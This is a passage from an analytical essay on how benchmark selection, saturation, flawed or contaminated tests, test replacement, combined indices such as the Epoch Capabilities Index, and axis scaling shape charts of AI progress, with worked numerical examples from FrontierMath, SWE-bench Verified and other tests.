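As with the largest training runs, a constant bias would not change the slope, but the slope does change while the practice is spreading. A company that goes from one variant to 27 gains about 2σ once, which is 10 to 130 points on the figures above. On a short trend line, that gain could easily look like faster progress.

Launch announcements leave even more room for choice. Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from a US high-school mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in 47% of the announcements. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these.

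Developers seem to report their benchmark scores honestly. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for instance, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison would miss a small exaggeration. Any bias is more likely to come from which scores developers leave out.

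Developers leave out most benchmarks when they report a model's scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible pairs. Many scores are missing for ordinary reasons, since a benchmark may not have existed yet or may not suit the model. But suppose a company runs ten tests, on which its new model gains 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 5. If it publishes only the five largest gains, they will average about 8.7 points. The study doesn't show that companies choose results this way, but an analyst who combines gains from successive announcements has no protection against it. Running every model on the same tests provides that protection.

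### Tests that a program can mark

Nearly all of these benchmarks need fixed answers or a program that can check the results, because expert marking is slow and expensive. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in 2025 announcements as testing mathematics at least in part, and three as testing coding. Even general-knowledge exams lean toward mathematics, which makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

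Developers train their models on the same kind of easily checked task that benchmarks use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a program can check answers immediately. The skills that are easiest to test are therefore also among the easiest to train, and would be even if developers never looked at a benchmark.

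Many developers look at benchmarks while building their models, and this can raise their scores. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same budget but with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks barely improved. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

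Familiarity with a type of question can also affect a model's score. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, on which the same models ranked quite differently. The two rankings agreed much better after every model had received the same preparation for each task. If newer models have had more of this practice than older ones, it accounts for part of the slope.

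The gains are real, even when a model has improved at mathematics because it was trained on mathematics, but they shouldn't be read as the pace of AI in general. As an invented example, suppose that ability doubles every 6 months on tasks a program can mark and every 12 months on other work. Averaging the growth rates over a test set in which 90% of tasks are markable gives a doubling time of 6.3 months. The same calculation for a job in which only 40% of tasks are markable gives 8.6 months. Measurements on messy real work are much scarcer than benchmark scores.

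Benchmarks can also influence which kinds of models researchers build. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer. They suggest that an equally plausible set of tasks might have encouraged work on other designs.

### The case for hard, current tests

Benchmark makers have a strong reason to keep choosing difficult new questions. MMLU had saturated by early 2025, and Phan and colleagues argue that only harder tests could still measure the leading models' progress. In the simplest statistical models of testing, the information that one answer gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a question that an AI model gets right half the time gives about as much information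 as five that it nearly always gets right.

Questions that are too hard also give little information under the same formula. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, so an average question gave about as little information as one on a test where the model scored 97%. Grok 4 scored 25%, and an average question gave seven times as much information. Because the organisers filtered questions so strictly, the exam measured the next generation of models better than the generation they had used to build it.

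A frontier curve needs questions selected for difficulty, but its makers can limit the distortion this causes. They can name the models used to filter the questions, leave those models out of the trend line, and run later models on a random sample of the rejected questions. A private set of questions, such as the one Phan and colleagues hold back, helps detect models that have memorised the public ones, but it doesn't correct for the filtering if its own questions were filtered in the same way.

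Withholding results is harder to justify. When Lin and Lin ranked models using all the reported benchmarks instead of a curated ten, the average correlation between their ranking and results on held-out benchmarks rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the extra scores contain useful information. Some of that information comes from easy tests, which no longer separate the leading models but can still separate the weaker ones near the start of a curve.

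## What happens to a curve when saturated tests are dropped and replaced?

Most readers of a progress curve want to know about the newest models, but an old test eventually saturates and no longer measures their improvement. The chart's makers can keep the test, which flattens the curve, or replace it, which can make the curve steeper or split it into two separate curves.

### Near the ceiling

Suppose each year's best model makes half as many mistakes on a test as the previous year's best. Suppose also that 6% of the test's official answers are wrong, and that no model ever gives those wrong answers.

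| Year | Real error rate | Score without faulty questions | Score with 6% faulty | Share of lost marks due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 56.4% | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 75.2% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 84.6% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 89.3% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 72% |

The models improve at the same rate throughout, but the yearly gain in score shrinks from about 19 points to just over 2. By the fifth year, flaws in the test account for most of the lost marks. Chance also has more effect on the later gains. On a 500-question test without such flaws, the gain from the first year to the second is about seven times its standard error, while the last gain is about twice its standard error.

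Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, followed much the same course. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4.1 scored less than 4 points higher than GPT-4, but this more than halved the distance to that limit.

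### When only unfinished tests stay on the chart

When models saturate a test, chart makers usually replace it with a harder one or add harder tasks to it, as METR did with its task suite in January 2026. This keeps the curve from flattening, but readers then see only tests that models have partly solved.

If AI improves by 10 points a year on a scale with no ceiling, and each test covers 20 points of that scale from its easiest question to its hardest, models take each test from 0 to 100% in two years. Every line on the chart then rises by 50 percentage points a year. If test makers switch to questions of more uniform difficulty, so that each test covers only 10 points of the scale, every line rises by 100 percentage points a year. Progress appears to have doubled in speed, although AI is still improving at the same rate.

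Real tests differ in how widely their questions vary in difficulty. MMLU's questions range from elementary to professional level, and the best score rose from 43.9% to 90.2% in about five years. The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a newer mathematics test, are all exceptionally hard, and the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Faster progress probably explains much of the difference, but in any period, scores on a test with a narrow range of difficulty would have approached the maximum sooner.

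How long a test takes to saturate also depends on when it is released. In the example above, a test released just as models can solve its easiest questions saturates in two years. If the same test had been released two years earlier, it would have taken four.

A chart of how long tests last before models master them can show lifespans shrinking when they are not. Suppose that a fifth of each year's new tests last one year, a fifth last two years, and so on up to five. At the end of 2026, an analyst plots only the tests that models have already mastered. All the tests launched at the start of 2022 are on the chart, with an average life of three years. Of those launched at the start of 2024, only the ones that lasted three years or less appear, and they average two. Those launched at the start of 2026 average one. Models therefore appear to master the 2026 tests three times as fast as the 2022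 tests, although the true average life is still three years. Analysts can correct this by including the tests that models have not yet mastered, with their ages so far, as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

### How many tests are full

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They then sorted by shape the 1,079 histories of record scores that had at least five results over at least a year. The record kept rising in 460 of them, rose early and then stopped in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 241.

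A record can stop rising because models have reached the test's ceiling, because nobody has found a better method, or because researchers have lost interest. The last reason is common, since about half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. The 241 late jumps show that it's risky to retire a test just because its curve is flat.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a stricter definition. A benchmark is saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. They measure saturation from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

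S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

The index S is 1 when the top five models tie, and it approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. About 43% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, age and the number of questions both stood out in a regression that considered many properties together, with larger tests less saturated. The sample may understate the effect of age, because it included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, and people tend to stop updating the leaderboards of saturated tests. The researchers also found no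 benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To stop test size from dominating the index, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. Using all 400 gives 0.44, which is moderate. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

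### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4, its hardest part, started in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. The best score at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

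These scores come from two versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven on 12 June 2026, after an audit. That left 43 problems, 41 of them private. Models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, noted that scores were higher across the board. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 58.5% on version 2, about 20 points above its old score.

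The 19 faulty problems help explain the size of that jump. If no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already three-fifths of that. The same adjustment raises the 5% at launch only to about 8%. The overall rise was therefore real and nearly as large as it looks, but on a chart that joins the two versions, the burst in June 2026 comes partly from repairing the test.

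Epoch AI had also changed the conditions earlier, in November 2025, when it gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that they read and write) because models were increasingly running out. It then retested only a selection of recent, high-performing models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Any older model that would have benefited from more tokens kept a score that was too low, which makes the curve steeper.

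OpenAI's role raises another doubt, because it funded FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, at least. The model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, a score of 97.6%. The best score can rise by only one more problem, so the curve will be nearly flat from here on, however quickly AI improves at mathematics.

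*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a replacement in the same month. It contains 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models resolved none.

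If the two tests were joined into one curve, the same model would fall from 97.6% to 3% within a month. Dropping Tier 4 instead leaves a new line that starts near zero and can only rise. Bloom also chose only conjectures that were still open, which excluded every problem AI had already solved, including three that were famous in their fields. This is a stricter form of the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam.

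The saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so even the new test would look highly saturated. Scores of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0% on 68 questions give an index of 0.78, which counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues anticipated such cases and warn against treating a cluster of low scores as a solved task.

### SWE-bench Verified

The standard coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a code change without seeing the tests that will check it.

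OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, the company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

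They found serious flaws in 82 of these problems, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as the exact name of a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody asked for, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. If correct work fails on all 82, the highest attainable score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was already within three percentage points of that, so its slow rise was poor evidence of a slowdown in AI.

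The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of particular problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description left out, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that parameter.

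Contamination raises scores while faulty tests lower them, so a model can score above the apparent ceiling. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95%, or 475 problems. Even if it solved all 418 sound problems, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from each project's conventions, or the reviewers may have judged some problems too harshly. Neither the apparent slowdown nor the later burst in a chart with scores of 74.9%, 80.9% and 95% is a reliable measure of coding ability.

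OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026), models that had scored about 70% on Verified scored about 23% on the public part of Pro. By June, Fable 5 had reached 80.3% on Pro, so coding had clearly improved a lot, regardless of the scores on Verified.

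Some analysts still run the old test, but their scores aren't all comparable either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed" and uses 484 of its 500 problems. In February 2026 Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, so a rise in scores around that date may be partly due to the upgrade.

### Joining the old series to the new

Leaderboards that combine several tests have this problem at every revision. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero. On four-option questions, the rescaling alone lowers a score of 62.5% to 50%.

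The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score and has gone through numbered versions. On version 4.1.1, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. But on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had tied with Fable 5.1 and scored 6 points higher than Sol. The discrepancy could come from a different version of the index or different model settings. Either way, a chart shouldn't mix the two sets of scores.

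A hypothetical leaderboard averages tests X, Y and Z in its first year, then replaces X, where scores are already close to the maximum, with a harder test, W.

| | X | Y | Z | W | Old average (X, Y, Z) | New average (W, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 40 |
| Model B | 97 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 74 | 55 |

Model A's score falls 25 points although the model hasn't changed. If the leaderboard shows A's score of 65 in the first year and B's 55 in the second, AI seems to have got worse, even though B beats A on every test.

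Price statisticians solve a similar problem when they update the basket of goods behind an inflation index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and multiply the new index by the ratio of old to new, so that the switch doesn't move the series. Here model A took both tests, so its scores give the ratio, 65/40 or 1.625, which converts B's 55 to about 89.

Linking removes the false decline, but it gives B a score of 89, when B would have scored 74 on the old tests. Adding back the 25 points A lost, instead of multiplying, gives 80. The choice matters because a 10% rise in a test score, unlike a 10% rise in a price, means different things at different levels. Linking also doesn't correct the slope. B gained 9 points on the old tests and 15 on the new ones, so a curve may steepen right after a change of tests only because the new tests have more room at the top.

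It's better to run the old models on the new test and plot only those scores. Epoch AI has done this for some models on FrontierMath, and Doroshenko's list ranks 30 entries on version 2 of Tier 4. Where that isn't possible, having scores for many models on both tests at least shows how scores on one correspond to scores on the other.

Even when models have taken both the old and new tests, their scores may not give a reliable way to convert between the two. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second edition from flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the new edition, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 39%. Converting with Sol's scores multiplies new scores by about 14, which gives Astra an impossible 557% on the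 old scale. Converting with Astra's scores multiplies them by about 2.6, which gives Sol 14% instead of its actual 78.5%. Astra had reached the old test's maximum score, and seeing the flaws in training may have raised the two models' old scores by different amounts.

The link from FrontierMath Tier 4 to the Erdős conjectures is weaker still, because the only model that scored above zero on the new test had scored almost the maximum on the old one. Developers also withdraw old models, so nobody can run them on new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the overlap method to many tests, but it too needs models that score well above zero and well below the maximum on more than one test.

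## Can one combined index remove the choice of benchmarks?

Converting scores from an old test to a new one by a fixed ratio fails near the top of the scale, as the impossible 557% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench showed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses an S-shaped curve instead and links 38 tests at once. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the five researchers; the other three worked at Epoch AI. Epoch AI now maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks.

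### From a table of scores to one scale

The method rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The same equation is a straight line if scores are written as logits: log(p/(1 − p)) = α_b × (C_m − D_b), where p is the score.

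Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the equation to item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. These models normally use answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used average scores on whole benchmarks because more detailed results weren't available for many benchmarks.

The researchers had 1,324 benchmark scores for 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, 253 free parameters in all, until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The fit uses only the scores and ignores release dates and training compute, so nothing in it forces the curve upwards.

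Here is an invented case with two tests and four models:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 27% | not run |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | 95% | 50% |
| D (newest) | not run | 73% |

A and D share no test. Setting X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. Each model's capability is then the logit of its score on X, which is about −1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. On Y, the logits are −1 for B and 0 for C. C is one unit more capable than B and its logit on Y is one higher, so Y also has a slope of 1. C scored 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty equals C's capability, 3. D's logit on Y is 1, which puts its capability at 4, five units above A's.

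The distance between A and D depends on the models in between. If C had scored 73% on Y, Y would have a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. D would then be at 3, only four units above A, even though the scores of A and D would be unchanged.

The curve also converts scores between ExploitBench's two editions better than a ratio does. If both editions have the same slope, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 78.5% on the old edition and 5.5% on the new one imply that the new edition is about 4.1 logits harder. GPT-6 Astra's 39% on the new edition then converts to about 98% on the old one, where it scored 100%.

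### What the index fixes

With this method, a chart can keep its saturated benchmarks and add new ones without starting a new line. Each benchmark distinguishes among models from its own period, and models tested on both old and new benchmarks connect the series. Scores near 0 or 100% stay in the data but have little effect. In the original fit, a score's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to (α × p(1 − p))², where p is the score and α is the benchmark's steepness, so a score of 95% counts for about 1/28 as much as a score of 50% on an equally steep benchmark.

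The trend does not depend on any single benchmark either. In data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). When they dropped a random share of the benchmarks and refitted everything, 100 times over, the median slope was 0.54 and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The results also changed little when they anchored the scale to a different benchmark or changed the number of benchmarks a model needed to be included. A clipped straight line fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did.

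The researchers also looked for signs that companies inflate their results. They estimated capabilities from recent benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported, and separately from recent benchmarks that none of them had reported. The first set's estimates were only 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. But the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

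As an outside check, they used the index to predict METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and testing it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons (an R² of 0.85), compared with an R² of 0.75 for GPQA Diamond's science questions. FrontierMath was the only benchmark to do better, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough models in common with METR's data to test, and their median R² was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than predicting the average for every model.

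This is decent evidence that the index captures something the benchmarks share with METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because capability scores and time horizons both rise steadily with release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate closely. The comparison with single benchmarks is also uneven, since each covers a different set of models. If the fitted relationship holds, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies time horizons by about 7.6 annually, so they double roughly every four months.

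### Which tests go in, and how much each counts

Dropping benchmarks at random shows how much the trend depends on which benchmarks happened to be included. It can't reveal a bias in the collection as a whole, because most random subsets have much the same mix of subjects. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, as popular benchmarks generally do.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the organisation looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It reduces the effect of selective reporting by running some tests itself and taking results from independent leaderboards. But different purposes call for different sets of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to produce a separate cyber index. Epoch AI also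 publishes indices for software engineering and mathematics. Its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, mentioned a plan to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, which would let sceptics test their objections.

The equation sets the weights automatically, and they are very unequal. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI's scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Because influence grows with the square of the slope, an ARC-AGI score near 50% counts about seven times as much as a WeirdML score near 50%, if both are equally noisy. This makes sense statistically, since a steeper test measures a model's position more precisely,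 but it doesn't mean that abstract puzzles are seven times as important.

The weights also depend on the fitting method. Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. The new fit treats scores near 0% and 100% as less noisy than scores in the middle, so a score of 95% now counts for roughly 1/5 as much as a score of 50%, up from 1/28 under least squares.

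A benchmark's weight in a combined index can depend on how its questions are grouped. Ho and colleagues point out that if an analyst splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, the fit in effect counts it twice, although the questions and answers are the same. Fitting the index to answers to individual questions would remove this effect, but few benchmarks publish those answers for many models.

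The choice of evaluation settings is less visible. When a model had several scores on one benchmark from different settings, the researchers kept the best. That score includes some luck, as does the best of several leaderboard entries. Recent models often come with several levels of reasoning effort, so keeping the best score may favour them slightly and steepen the curve.

### One number for ability

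The equation gives each model a single capability score across all benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this assumption plainly false but useful, and their prediction errors show where it fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding problems of SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Claude's index would therefore rise if the set included more coding tests and fall if it included more image tests.

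Greg Burnham examined nearly the same data with principal components analysis, which finds underlying patterns in the differences between models. Two patterns explained most of the variation. One was close to the ECI. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models. The ECI is still a good summary, since its predictions had an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

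*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. The researchers named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and legacy question answering, based on the benchmarks that depend most on each. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than a one-ability version, and the difference was about thirty times its stated uncertainty. Part of that advantage may come from the nine groups of humans the lab included as test-takers, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

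Fitting more dimensions also requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the lab's table of scores was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, with a larger expected improvement when more time has passed. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds progress over time into the estimates, which the one-dimensional index does not do. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, though the results for frontier models did not change.

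### Weak links and moving scores

An index can compare GPT-3 with a model from 2026 only through a chain of models and tests in between, and parts of that chain have little data. The lab found that the eight benchmarks most typical of legacy question answering had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. Its estimates of that ability in recent models therefore came from the added assumptions.

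Ho and colleagues had data on few models from before 2023 and left them out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the slope from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, a larger change than most random removals of benchmarks produced. With these models included, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had the opposite impression. The researchers suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, but they warn that the estimates for the earliest models are unreliable.

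The difficulty of the newest tests is also hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, and the researchers suspect that their estimates are too high. Epoch AI now includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which guards against rating a model on scores that contain little information.

The fit also doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same number, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 0.55 units a year on the original scale becomes roughly 13 points a year. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable, and any doubling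 time for the index would depend on where zero was set. The choice of an S-curve also helps determine which differences in capability count as equal.

The index comes from fitting all the scores together, so adding a benchmark can change a model's index even if nobody has retested the model. Charts from different months therefore come from slightly different fits.

### Anthropic's internal version

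Companies can run the same method on their own data. Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) in April 2026 in its system card (a report on capabilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses it to look for changes in its own pace of progress.

| | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 41, listed publicly | hundreds, mostly internal |
| Models | from many developers | about 300, mostly from Epoch AI's data |
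| Trend line | leading models of any developer | Anthropic's leading models |
| Can outsiders recompute it? | yes, the code is public | no, most scores are unpublished |

Internal tests let a company run all its models under the same conditions, and models are less likely to have seen private questions in training. But Anthropic builds the models, chooses the benchmarks and interprets the result. Its internal data and the public scores have few benchmarks and models in common, so the company warns against comparing AECI values with the public ECI.

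Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and acknowledges that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It uses the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, which it notes is itself a kind of selection. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio of recent to earlier progress changed, which is a stricter test than removing benchmarks at random. It found the ratio relatively stable but gave no figures for the separate removals.

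In its later system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put the model at 162.1, with a wide interval from 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5 was at 161.3, based on 67. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, quotes Anthropic's earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, fitted to eight models. At that pace, the interval for Opus 5 spans about eight months of progress. The interval is wide partly because most of the available benchmarks were already too easy for models at this level.

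The true uncertainty is probably larger than Anthropic's intervals, which come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these samples share most of their benchmarks, the results vary less than they would with entirely new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average, they would vary half as much. If the AECI behaves similarly, the intervals should be about twice as wide, before allowing for any bias in which benchmarks the staff track.

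Outsiders have had to read Anthropic's internal ECI scores off a chart. A statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI did this for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* and found that the scores matched METR's time horizons with an R² above 0.99. The consultant also noticed that the first version of the chart had set the wrong one of Anthropic's two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models at 130. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card.

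## How do the units and scaling of the axes change the shape of a curve?

Suppose the best available model's odds of success on a test triple each year. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and a score of 75% means odds of 3.

| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in points | Error rate | Fall in error rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
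| 1 | 1 | 50% | | 50% | | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 25 | 25% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 90% | 15 | 10% | 60% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.6% | 64% | 3.3 |

Measured in percentage points, progress slows sharply. The error rate falls by at least half every year, and by a slightly larger share each time, so on that measure progress speeds up a little. The logit, the logarithm of the odds, rises by 1.1 every year and forms a straight line.

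In the three years before year 1, the same process gives scores of 3.6%, 10% and 25%. Although the odds tripled every year, an analyst would report that scores were rising faster and faster if they had only the early years, and that progress was slowing if they had only the later ones.

Percentage points are the right unit when each completed task is worth the same. If a company sends a model 1,000 requests a day, a gain of one point means ten more handled requests a day, whatever the starting score. Error rates matter more when failures do serious damage or when a job has many steps. If a job has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 75% of the time finishes 0.3% of jobs. At 90% it finishes 12%, and at 96.4% it finishes 48%. The gain from 90% to 96.4% looks the smallest in the table, but it adds the most finished jobs.

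The logit is best for comparing progress across a wide range of scores, which is why the combined indices use it. Near 0% and 100%, however, a single problem can change it a lot. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. If it had solved one fewer, its logit would be 0.7 lower, whereas one problem in the middle of the scale changes the logit by only 0.1. If it had solved all 41, its logit would be infinite. A logit chart also distorts progress if it assumes the wrong maximum score. If 6% of the official answers in the example are wrong and no model gives them, scores can't exceed 94%, and the yearly logit gains are 0.99, 0.83 and 0.57 instead of a steady 1.1, so the line flattens instead of staying straight.

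Quantities with no upper limit and a true zero, such as training compute or task length, suit a logarithmic axis. On that axis, an increase in task length from one minute to two covers the same distance as an increase from one day to two, but the two increases may not be equal gains in ability.

### Sudden jumps

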